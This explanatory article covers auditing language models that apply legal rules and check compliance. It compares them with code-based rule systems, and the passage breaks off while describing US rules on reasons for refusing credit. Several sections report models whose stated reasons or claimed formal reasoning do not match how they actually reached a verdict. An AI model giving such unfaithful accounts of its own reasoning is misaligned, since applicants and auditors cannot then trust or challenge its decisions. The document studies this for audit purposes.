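# Auditing how language models reason when they interpret law and check compliance

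## Two ways a machine can apply a legal rule

Public agencies and companies use software to apply legal rules to individual cases, for example to decide whether a family gets a benefit, how much tax is due on a house sale, or whether a company's conduct breaches a data-protection duty. In the older method, a programmer writes each rule in code and the machine executes it as written. In the newer one, an operator gives the case to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word, and takes the answer it generates. *Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that compliance systems of the newer kind are already deployed.

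Both methods produce a verdict, such as "eligible" or "ineligible", but they differ in where the machine keeps the rule while applying it. An audit is a systematic check of whether people should rely on those verdicts, and it has to start from that difference.

### A rule written as code

Under a hypothetical benefits rule, a household qualifies if its monthly income is at most 2,000 euros, unless its savings exceed 10,000 euros. The savings limit does not apply if a member of the household is disabled.

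Three yes-or-no conditions carry the whole rule. Write I for income within the limit, S for savings above the limit and D for a disabled member. Then:

eligible = I and (not S or D)

The bracket holds if the savings stay within the limit, or if the household has a disabled member, or both. Now take a household with an income of 1,800 euros, savings of 14,000 euros and one disabled member. An explicit rule system, meaning software in which each legal rule stands as code or logic and runs as written, works through the formula and can keep a record of the rules and facts it used. That record is the trace:

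```
income 1,800 is at most 2,000        I = true
savings 14,000 exceed 10,000         S = true
household has a disabled member      D = true
not S or D  =  false or true         true
I and (not S or D)                   eligible
```

The household's savings are too high, but it still qualifies because it has a disabled member (D). Without that member, the fourth line would be false and the household would not qualify. A clerk could work this out on paper without running the program. I, S and D allow only eight combinations, three of them eligible, and checking them all would take a few minutes.

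Someone still has to decide whether "income" in the formula means income before or after tax, whose savings count, and what counts as a disability. But those decisions are recorded in the definitions of I, S and D, where another person can find them and object.

People have treated statutes this way for decades. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986), Sergot, Sadri and colleagues translated most of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language whose programs are made of rules like "A if B and C". The Act's opening provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if a parent is a citizen or has settled there, and the Prolog rule follows that wording almost clause by clause. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months in the summer of 1983 without expert legal help. About 150 rules ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory, and the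 team estimated that the complete Act would need about 500.

A user could also query the trace. In the printed example, a user asks whether Peter, born in the UK on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. When the program requests the name of Peter's father, the user can type "why" to see the rule that the answer is needed for. After the verdict, the user can type "how" to see the rule and facts used to reach it, then ask "how" again about any of those facts.

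The limits of this approach also appeared early. The Act does not define vague phrases such as "good character", so the program assumed that they applied and gave qualified answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Negation caused more trouble because the program treated whatever it could not prove as false. This suits many exceptions but has odd effects. Under the invented benefits rule, a household that leaves the savings box blank would pass the savings test, while one that leaves the disability box blank would lose its exemption.

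The Act presumes that an abandoned infant has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Under a simple coding of that section, a child with no parent on record would be counted as having no qualifying parent and denied citizenship, the opposite of what the Act intends. Sergot and colleagues caught this error by reasoning through the rule as written.

Drafters of statutes state a general rule and then make exceptions to it, and *CUTECat* (2024), a work on automated testing of legal programs, notes that these exceptions are often scattered over several articles. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) designed the programming language Catala around this structure. One of their test cases is section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which lets a taxpayer exclude the gain on the sale of a home from taxable income. A later paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000, and a paragraph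 after that raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples. In Catala, the code for each paragraph appears directly beneath the legal text, and the programmer marks the $500,000 cap as an exception to the $250,000 one.

When a Catala program runs, it evaluates the exceptions before the general case:

- If exactly one exception applies, its result stands.
- If none applies, the program falls back on the general case.
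- If two apply and the programmer has given neither priority, the program stops with an error.

The benefits rule has this structure. A household passes the savings test by default. Savings above 10,000 euros are an exception that makes it fail, and having a disabled member is an exception to that exception. The household with 14,000 euros meets both conditions, so it passes. Merigoux and colleagues also coded the French family benefits and found a bug in the official software in the process.

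Explicit rule systems, or contracts written as code, have been adopted in credit, insurance, welfare and pensions, according to *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025). Researchers also use rule systems as answer keys. *OpenExempt* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning, describes an earlier dataset, SARA, in which Prolog code computes the correct solutions to tax problems so that researchers can score language models against them. But people had to write each SARA scenario by hand, and the dataset contains only a few hundred. This reliance on manual work is the general complaint about explicit rule systems. Billi and colleagues add that laypeople struggle to follow the code and its output, that updates are expensive, and that ambiguous legal language is hard to encode.

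### The same case in a language model

A language model can apply a legal rule without a programmer writing the rule out. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The model produces all its output, including a legal verdict, by repeating that step.

A tokenizer first splits the text of the benefits case into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary; in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, "cat" becomes token 1777. The model then replaces each number with a vector, a long list of numbers it can do arithmetic on. From then on, the model represents the case only as activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Activations change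 with every input, while the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay the same from case to case. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

The activations pass through a stack of layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of one layer as an addition:

h(new) = h(old) + attention + feed-forward

Here h is the vector at one position in the text. The attention term brings in information from other positions, so the vector at the end of the prompt can draw on both "14,000" and "disabled". The feed-forward term transforms the information already at that position. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

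To get a verdict, the operator can end the prompt with "This household is" and compare the probabilities of "eligible" and "ineligible". Jurafsky and Martin describe the same method for deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. Suppose the two probabilities, again invented, are 0.9 and 0.1. Software that always takes the most probable token should answer "eligible" every time. Software that samples, drawing the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, will answer "ineligible" in about one run in ten for the same household. Hude, in *Toward a Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Structure and Process International Tax Law*, lists this inconsistency among the main reasons lawyers hesitate to trust language models, since a logic-based system gives identical outputs for identical inputs.

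The model often generates a paragraph of reasons before its verdict. It computes each token from the text before it, so when it generates the word "eligible", it is using the facts, the instructions and its own sentences about savings and disability. Those sentences may have influenced the verdict or had no effect on it, and a reader can't tell which from their wording.

No line of the model's arithmetic corresponds to "not S or D". The arithmetic may be equivalent to that formula, or it may only loosely associate the word "disabled" with approving benefits. Both produce the same answer for this household. Hude describes the decision as spread over billions of parameters instead of explicit rules, so an inspector can no longer read the rule or follow a trace from fact to verdict.

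### Where the model gets the rule

The operator of such a system can arrange things in three ways, and the arrangement determines what can go wrong.

In the simpler way, the operator puts the text of the rule into the prompt together with the case. Jurafsky and Martin note that a prompt changes only the context and the activations, not the parameters. The rule therefore affects only the current answer, which also depends on what the model learned in training. This is convenient because the operator only has to edit one sentence if the ministry raises the income limit to 2,200 euros. But that sentence may have no effect on the answer, even if the model scores well on test cases. As Sadhu and colleagues point out, a correct verdict that made no use of the rule looks identical to one that required it.

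The operator can also leave the rule out and rely on the model to recall it from training. *LegalOne* (2026) describes a family of legal reasoning models trained to do this through a memorization task, in which they get only a statute's name or an article's number and must complete the original wording. The reward depends on how closely the output overlaps with the true text, because an error in recall can spread through all the reasoning that follows. The invented benefits rule appears in no training text, so a model given only the household's details has nothing to recall, yet it may well produce a fluent verdict from other benefit rules it saw in training. A real limit that parliament changed after the training data ended would cause the same problem and be harder to notice.

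In the last arrangement, which again uses an explicit rule system, the model translates the legal text into code or logic, a step known as autoformalization, and other software runs the result. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) applies this to section 121, the home-sale provision. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate the section into Prolog rules and later GPT-5 to refine the program. The test case was a known flaw in the statute. For a couple who only partly qualify, one reading allows an exclusion of $500,000 and another allows $375,000. The Prolog program, which had both readings coded into it, flagged the conflict and returned the same result on every run. When asked directly, GPT-4o found the conflict under only one of three prompting strategies. The comparison covers one flaw in one section, so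 it is more an illustration of the arrangement than a measure of how well it works.

People can code the statute themselves and leave the model to translate only the facts of each case, or they can have the model code some of the rules too, which is much harder. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) reports that smaller models solved no more than a handful of tax cases when they had to code part of the statute without worked examples, though this setting was the most successful for OpenAI's o3. Either way, the program again produces a trace of its steps, but those steps follow the model's translation, which may differ from the law.

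### What an audit asks

Four questions follow from all this, and the invented household is enough to show what each one means.

A case can be reworded without changing anything legally relevant, for example by mentioning the savings before the income or by writing "EUR 14 000" instead of "14,000 euros". An explicit rule system that receives the same values for I, S and D must return the same verdict for both versions. A language model receives different tokens and therefore computes different activations, and its design doesn't guarantee that "eligible" remains the most probable answer.

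An auditor can test whether a model's answer depends on the rule by deleting the disability exception from the supplied text. Checking that the answer is stable isn't enough, since a model that called every household eligible would be perfectly stable. Without the exception, the rule is "I and not S", and the household with 14,000 euros should be ineligible. If the model's verdict doesn't change, the exception made no difference to it in this case. Sadhu and colleagues ran tests of this type across 20 regulatory and platform-policy domains, deleting the rule, replacing it with another or negating its obligations while keeping the case the same.

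An auditor can test whether a model's stated reasons reflect its decision by changing a fact the model cited and running the case again. If the model writes that the household qualifies because one member is disabled, and the verdict is still "eligible" after that fact is changed, the disability did not determine the verdict, however sound the explanation looked. Using formal notation does not prevent this problem. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate contract clauses into logic and then state what followed from it. They also ran the same logic through a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. All five models sometimes reported conclusions that the solver's result contradicted, without having carried out the formal reasoning their answers implied.

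When a model turns legal text into code, a single misplaced bracket can make an extracted rule wrong in a way that a test may miss. Suppose the model writes "(I and not S) or D" where the benefits rule requires "I and (not S or D)". The two formulas agree on six of the eight combinations, including the household with 1,800 euros of income and 14,000 in savings, so a test on that household would pass. But the faulty code would also pay the benefit to a household with a disabled member and an income of 5,000 euros a month, which the rule excludes.

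## What can no longer be inspected when a language model applies the rule

Anyone can find the misplaced bracket in the formula "(I and not S) or D" by comparing it with the text of the benefits rule, because both can be read. An inspector of an explicit rule system can also list every rule, see which exceptions take priority over others, change one rule without changing the others, check that the rules cover every case, and trace a verdict to a dated piece of legal text. With a language model, some of these checks can only be done by experiment, and others have no substitute.

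### Listing the rules and reading one alone

Printing the Prolog version of the British Nationality Act gives the complete list of its rules, and each rule has a meaning by itself. In the Catala version of section 121, a reader can find how long a seller must have owned a home by going to the code under the relevant paragraph of the statute. Merigoux and colleagues require periods of ownership there that add up to at least 730 days.

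An inspector can print two things from a language model: the supplied rule, which is the text the operator hopes the model will apply, and the parameters, which are billions of unlabeled numbers.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that breaking a model down into neurons, the single entries of its activation vectors, fails because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. An auditor therefore can't expect to find one neuron for "savings above the limit". Attention heads, which compute the attention term in each layer, have the same problem, and some information seems to be spread across several layers.

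A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons as long as few of them are active at once. A toy network with two neurons shows how. It gives each of the three conditions in the benefits rule its own pair of numbers:

```
income within the limit    ( 1.0,   0.0 )
savings above the limit    (-0.5,   0.87)
disabled member            (-0.5,  -0.87)
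```

An inspector can test for a condition by multiplying the activations by its pair, entry by entry, and adding the results. If only the income condition holds, the activations are (1, 0), which gives a score of 1 for income and −0.5 for each of the others. Two numbers can therefore represent three concepts, but the first neuron takes part in all three, so it doesn't stand for any one of them. If all three conditions hold, as they do for the household with 14,000 euros, the pairs add up to (0, 0), the same as if none of them held. In real models, which have thousands of dimensions, concepts interfere with each other far less, but the inspector doesn't know how many concepts there are or which numbers represent them.

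Automated methods for separating the concepts mixed together in a model's activations lose information. In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues describe a test that replaced GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction built from 16 million separate features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the reconstruction was missing much of what GPT-4 used. Sharkey and colleagues also note that the field has no satisfying definition of a feature. Tools that read activations can still detect particular pieces of information, but this is a narrower task than listing the rules the model applies.

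Even a perfect unmixing might not produce anything a lawyer would recognise. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned to add numbers the way hours add up on a clock face. It used a Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A model that gets every benefits case right could be using a method just as unlike the rule "not S or D".

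### Which exception outranks which

An inspector can read the ranking of exceptions in a Catala program before it runs, but has to infer a language model's ranking from its verdicts. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did this with 225 cases under four sets of rules. They tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, though not every model on every set. Each model received the full text of the rules and the applicant's details as labelled values, such as age and flight hours, so it didn't have to extract facts from a story. They ran each case three times and took the majority verdict.

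One set is an invented statute on spacecraft crews. A candidate needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt, whatever their age and whatever the mission. As a formula:

```
ready = (500 hours and licence)
        or (aged 60 or over and not orbital)
        or 1,000 hours
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualifies through the last line. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this person in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 correctly accepted them every time. Simpson and colleagues think the failing models treated the exemption for veterans as if it depended on age.

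The table gives the share of wrong verdicts for the four models that they tested most widely.

| Rules and cases | Structure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life in the UK requirement, 56 cases | alternatives only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| English language requirement, 43 cases | several routes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.3% |
| Spacecraft crews, 68 cases, March | three-level exceptions | 0% | 10.3% | 8.8% | 25.0% |
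| Spacecraft crews, 68 cases, April | three-level exceptions | not retested | 1.5% | 11.8% | not retested |
| Construction insurance, 58 cases, March | five-level exceptions | 3.4% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Construction insurance, 74 cases, April | five-level exceptions | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | not tested |

Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models start to fail when rules contain nested exceptions. The larger models made no errors on the shallow rules, but errors don't rise steadily with depth. Sonnet made fewer on the five-level insurance clause than on the three-level statute. The sets also differ in more than depth, since the two shallow ones are real British requirements, which may well have been in the models' training data, and the two deep ones are invented. The researchers also wrote 20 of the 68 spacecraft cases after seeing what the models got wrong.

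The change between March and April matters more for an inspector. In March, the researchers reran the seven spacecraft cases that Opus 4.6 had failed, ten times each, and it failed all 70 runs. In April, with the same model name, prompt and test program, it failed only one case out of 68. Anthropic had announced no new version. If an explicit rule system had changed like this, comparing the old and new code would show which line was different.

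All three authors work for Aethis, which develops the rule engine that the paper recommends as the alternative. The company is piloting the engine in British immigration advice. The engine scores 100% on all 225 cases, as expected, because the answer key consists of the rules it runs. The lead author, who isn't a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance professional checked them. The team also tried nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning tests, with a language model extracting the facts for the engine. On the six tasks that the team had picked at random, the engine's lead over the two Claude models was not statistically significant.

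To their credit, the researchers published their cases and results. They also withdrew an earlier finding that GPT-5.4 did badly at a low reasoning setting, after a repeat gave 11 correct answers out of 11 instead of 7. The individual failures are stronger evidence than the comparison with the engine, because anyone can check the 59-year-old's case by hand.

### Changing one rule and leaving the others alone

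If the ministry raises the income limit from 2,000 to 2,200 euros, a programmer changes one number in the formula. The verdicts change only for households with incomes between those amounts, and reading the formula is enough to confirm this.

Making the same edit in a prompt may change too little or too much. Sadhu and colleagues found that verdicts often stay the same even when auditors delete the whole rule. Simpson and colleagues tried to repair the spacecraft errors by telling Opus 4.6 to evaluate each exemption independently, which is correct advice. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. The model now approved candidates with 499 hours and candidates with expired medical certificates, although the new instruction concerned neither hours nor certificates. A second run produced the same totals with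 slightly different cases. GPT-5.4 got only one fewer case right with the instruction, so the damage depends heavily on the model.

Material in the prompt other than the rule can matter as much as the rule itself. One LegalBench task asks whether a contract clause contains a promise not to sue. With the standard prompt, which includes a few worked examples, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 304 of 308 clauses. On the 154 clauses set aside for the final test, it scored 53.9% with the examples and 92.9% without them, using the same description of the rule. The rule the model applies therefore depends on everything in the prompt, so an inspector can't determine it by reading only the supplied rule.

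Putting the formal version of a rule into the prompt doesn't necessarily help. When Yadamsuren and colleagues gave GPT-4o, now an old model, their Prolog rules for section 121, its reasoning changed but its performance did not improve significantly.

### Proving that no case falls between the rules

Businesses often write their rules as decision tables, in which each row states some conditions and an outcome. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) represents such a table geometrically. Each input, such as income or savings, is an axis, and each row is a box in the resulting space. Where two boxes overlap, two rules apply to the same case, and cases outside every box have no rule. For example, if one row covers incomes below 2,000 euros and another covers incomes above 2,000, an income of exactly 2,000 falls in neither box. The paper's algorithm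 for finding gaps detects this even if nobody thought to test that amount. Calvanese and colleagues ran their algorithms on large tables derived from lending data.

A language model returns some verdict on any input, even one that falls into a gap in the rule. Simpson and colleagues found an example in a further set of 20 insurance cases that they designed to be hard. The policy pays for damage that results from the failure of a defective part. It pays for damage done merely to reach the part only on large projects, and only if the claim has first passed an earlier condition. In one case, on a £200 million project, the claim met the large-project condition but failed the earlier one, so the policy didn't cover it. Three of the four model configurations answered that it did, although commentary in the supplied text describes this gap. Only GPT-5.4 at a low reasoning setting answered correctly.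 At its default setting, GPT-5.4 did no extended reasoning on any of the 20 cases.

More testing reduces doubt about a model's accuracy but doesn't remove it. GPT-5.4 answered all 68 spacecraft cases correctly in March, which by the paper's calculation is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 94.7% on cases of that type. The benefits formula can be checked completely by testing eight combinations of inputs, but there is no such list for a model that accepts free text.

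### The trace and the date

The benefits program's trace contains the line "not S or D = true" because the program computed it in reaching the verdict. A model's stated reasons are additional text that it generates, and tests have shown that they can mislead. Simpson and colleagues, for example, asked for the verdict before the reasoning, so the reasoning can't have produced the verdict. Some models generate reasoning before they answer, but the user may never see it.

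A trace can also be followed to a particular version of the law. South Korea changed its definition of small and medium-sized enterprises in 2015, and a transitional provision let companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018. A company above the new size limits could therefore still count as a small or medium-sized enterprise in March 2017. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote these rules as dated code and compared the results with the status that listed companies had disclosed, across 10,901 company-years. Agreement was 83–86% without the transitional provision and 89–90% with it. Someone who finds that a rule like this is missing from the code can add it, with its start and end dates, and see how the results change.

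The law that a language model learned in training has no such labels. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but courts still apply the old law to many disputes over earlier events. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 judgments from after the change. They gave nine models the facts and claims and asked which provisions applied, and in which version. Each of four runs used 100 cases under the old law and 100 under the new. On a scale where 1 means every provision and version matches the judgment, all nine models scored above 0.7 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases.

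The models had the relevant knowledge. When shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Civil Code or an older statute, they were right at least 88% of the time, and they correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the transitional rules. When Huang and colleagues added a hint about the timing of laws to the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from about 0.13 to 0.5, while Claude Opus 4.6's reached only about 0.1. An operator can avoid the problem by supplying the right version of the text, but a person or another program has to choose that version first.

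### What the provider keeps back

Examining parameters and activations requires an open-weight model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their strongest models as online services, withhold the weights and often show users only a summary of the reasoning text. Customers also can't control every setting. Simpson and colleagues could set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero for the Claude models, but OpenAI doesn't offer this setting for the GPT-5 family. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-5.3 between the researchers' March and April tests, so nobody can repeat the results for that model.

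### Code hides choices too

Explicit rules written as code can also be nearly unreadable. Merigoux and colleagues describe the French income tax program as 80,000 lines in a private language from 1990, plus 6,000 lines of another, and say that only the handful of experts who maintain the program can audit it.

A deeper objection, which applies to tidy code as well, is that a programmer has to settle what the law leaves open before the program can run. Section 121 requires a seller to have owned and used the home for two years out of five. The Catala team had to decide how many days make two years, and whether the seller must have owned the home and lived in it at the same time. A regulation settles the first question by fixing a year at 365 days, but no such regulation defines a word like "reasonable".

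The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of legal language open texture. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates might or might not be. Hart thought some of this openness was desirable, because lawmakers can't foresee every case and an official facing an actual case can choose better.

A programmer has to choose an interpretation in advance, and programmers choose differently. In an experiment Bae cites, legally trained people turned parts of the Australian Copyright Act into code, and their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Bae also examines German rules that let hospitals provide certain treatments only above a minimum number of cases. The decision depends partly on whether there are "justified substantial doubts", a judgement that Bae considers impossible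 to encode. Over four years, the share of sites below the threshold that nevertheless received permission rose from 34% to 64%.

Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, argues in *Code-Driven Law* (2020) that code fixes one reading of a rule, whereas written law stays open to argument about what its words mean in a new situation. Laurence Diver, in *Computational Legalism and the Affordance of Delay in Law* (2020), focuses on the delay between a written rule's text and its effect. During that delay, a person can interpret the rule or challenge someone else's interpretation, but code takes effect at once.

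A language model seems to escape part of this criticism, because the word "reasonable" can stay in the prompt as it stands in the statute and the model can respond to facts that no programmer foresaw. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) uses this flexibility in a system that decides whether evidence is hearsay, roughly a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that what it asserts is true. In one test case, a man smiled and nodded when an officer asked whether he had punched someone. The language model decides whether the nod is a statement, and a solver then applies the rule, which legal experts have written and can read. With OpenAI's o1, dividing the work this way raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.714 to 0.929 on 95 test cases. An inspector can now read the rule but still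 can't see how the model decided whether the nod was a statement.

### Which losses survive the objection

The objection is a weak reason to use a model where the law is precise. Terms such as 1,000 flight hours or a limit of 2,000 euros have no open texture, and models have ranked exceptions wrongly in rules with such terms. Much of tax and benefits law consists of similar thresholds, dates and exceptions. An agency that replaces code with a language model for those parts loses every check described above, even though the law leaves nothing there for the model to interpret.

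When a rule contains vague terms, less that could be inspected is lost by replacing code with a language model. A proof that the rules leave no gaps covers only cases as the programmer chose to describe them, and a program trace that contains "reasonable = true" explains very little. But the model also has to decide how the vague term applies, and it does so anew for each case. Its verdict can take effect as quickly as a program's, so Diver's worry applies to both.

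Wang and Gilpin (2026), in *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, relabelled contracts for which legally trained annotators had marked the conclusions that follow from the text. They used a strict standard, under which a conclusion follows only if it cannot be false while the contract is true. Many conclusions no longer qualified, because the annotators had drawn on background knowledge that the contract didn't state. The five models they tested also went beyond the text, and their most common error was to report that a conclusion followed when the text left it open. A lawyer who relies on an unstated assumption can name it when a colleague asks, but a model's answer may give no sign that it relied on one.

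When a programmer defines "reasonable" as "within 30 days", the definition may be poor, but it is the same for every applicant, and someone who misses the deadline by a day can challenge the definition. When a language model applies the rule, the applicant has only the verdict and any reasons given with it, and the model may interpret the word differently for the next applicant.

Secrecy and bad programming are also easier to undo in code than in a language model. Merigoux and colleagues were outside the small group that maintains the French tax computation, but they worked out how it operates, and Bae reports that their software passed all 476 of the tax administration's usable test cases for 2018. If a provider published a model's weights, outsiders would still have to find the rule in them.

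## Deciding what the audit must establish

An auditor's first job is to replace statements such as "the model applies the benefits rule properly" with claims that a definite result could refute. Nobody can test that statement until someone specifies which households it covers, which version of the model it concerns and what would count as a failure. One claim about the invented benefits rule might be that, among households with an income within the limit and savings above 10,000 euros, the model finds those with a disabled member eligible and those without one ineligible. Anyone can test this claim by writing pairs of cases that differ only in whether the household has a disabled member, running the model on them and counting the pairs on which the claim fails.

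What an audit must establish depends on who relies on the model's verdict, what they do with it, and which legal duties apply. Some duties require a true account of how the system reached its verdict, while others require only reasons that would justify the verdict in law, or only records. An auditor who confuses these will run the wrong test, because a complete log can contain a false explanation, and a model can write a sound legal argument that had no influence on its verdict.

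### Three uses of one model

Suppose a court, a benefits office and a manufacturer all use the same language model.

The court uses the model as a research assistant. A judge asks which provisions bear on a dispute, and the model returns a list of authorities with a summary of each. The judge reads the authorities, decides the case and writes the reasons. An appeal court will examine the judge's reasons, so it matters little how the model arrived at its list. The judge does need to know that the authorities exist, the summaries are accurate and the provisions were in force at the relevant time. The models that Huang and colleagues tested did badly on that last point when a dispute fell under China's old law. An authority missing from the list is harder to notice than a wrong one, so an auditor should also check whether the list changes when the judge rephrases the question.

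The benefits office uses the model to decide applications. A refusal costs the family money, and the refusal letter may be the only explanation they can challenge. The auditor needs evidence that the verdict depends on the current rule, including its exceptions, and that the reason given in the letter affected the verdict. An audit of a bank that refuses loans this way needs the same evidence.

The manufacturer uses the model to screen supplier contracts against its compliance policy. A compliance officer reads the contracts that the model flags, and nobody reads the rest. A false alarm wastes the officer's time, but a missed breach may go unnoticed for years. The audit's main claims are therefore about missed breaches and whether the screening still follows the policy after the company amends it. The officer forms an independent view of each flagged contract, so a misleading explanation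 does less harm than it would in a refusal letter.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats the first two uses as high-risk. Annex III, its list of such uses, includes systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, and systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, unless they are used to detect fraud. The list does not include supplier contracts, but a compliance screen that monitors employees' behaviour might fall under its entry on employment.

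Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A tool that only finds documents for a judge might qualify, but one that proposes how the law applies to the facts would be less likely to. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on this classification, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

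Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisation using such a system to keep the logs for at least six months. A log is useful for auditing a language model if it contains the full prompt, the answer, and the versions of the model and the supplied rule. Even that log lacks the step-by-step trace that an explicit rule system produces.

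Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state its accuracy and limits. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand those limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on the system too much, and override it. Neither article requires a true account of the system's computation. An auditor can still test the oversight by adding wrong verdicts with fluent explanations to the cases reviewers see, and counting how many of those verdicts the reviewers catch.

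Article 86 gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

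A caseworker can explain the main elements of a decision by writing an ordinary legal justification. But the system's role in the decision is a factual matter that an auditor can check against records. If a benefits office says that its caseworkers decide and the model only advises, its records should show caseworkers sometimes departing from the model's verdict. An auditor who finds no departures in thousands of cases has reason to doubt the office's explanation.

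Most of these duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the postponement covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act.

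Article 86, which gives people the right to an explanation, is outside that chapter. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Omnibus left the general start date unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. On that reading, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in Chapter III, so an organisation could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027. A benefits office would gain little from winning this argument, because data-protection law already gives applicants a similar right.

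### The procedure "actually applied"

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If such a decision relies on a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. If a national law authorises the decision, as one might for benefits, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

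A system may still fall under these rules even if a clerk signs the letter. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to contract with someone. A benefits office whose caseworkers nearly always adopt the model's verdict could face the same argument.

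In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal.

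An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, the value the company had assigned her on each factor, and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation. But the CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", even if the processing was complex. The Court added that, for profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

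This comes closer than any of the AI Act's duties to requiring a true account of the computation. A justification written afterwards, unconnected to how the system reached its result, does not describe what the system "actually applied", even if it is legally sound. But the account can be simple, and the Court's suggestion about different data gives an auditor a prediction to check. If a lender says that another 200 euros of monthly income would have led to approval, the auditor can rerun the application with that income. A second refusal shows that the statement was false. An approval confirms the statement only for that change, since the model may have followed a different principle from the one the lender described.

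The case concerned a conventional scoring company, which could look up its own formula. A benefits office that uses a language model may not know which principles the model applied, and asking the model produces only more stated reasons. The office would have to run experiments to confirm its explanation before sending it to anyone.

The law rarely holds human officials to this standard. A judge may decide by instinct and find the reasons later, and an appeal court will ask only whether those reasons are sound. That is a fair argument against applying the standard to the research assistant, since a judge adopts the assistant's reasons and answers for them. But an automated refusal should meet the standard, because no official has weighed the case. If the letter gives a reason that played no part in the decision, the applicant may spend the appeal disputing something that would not have changed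 the result.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can simply list "length of residence" as a reason, without describing the computation that combined it with other factors.

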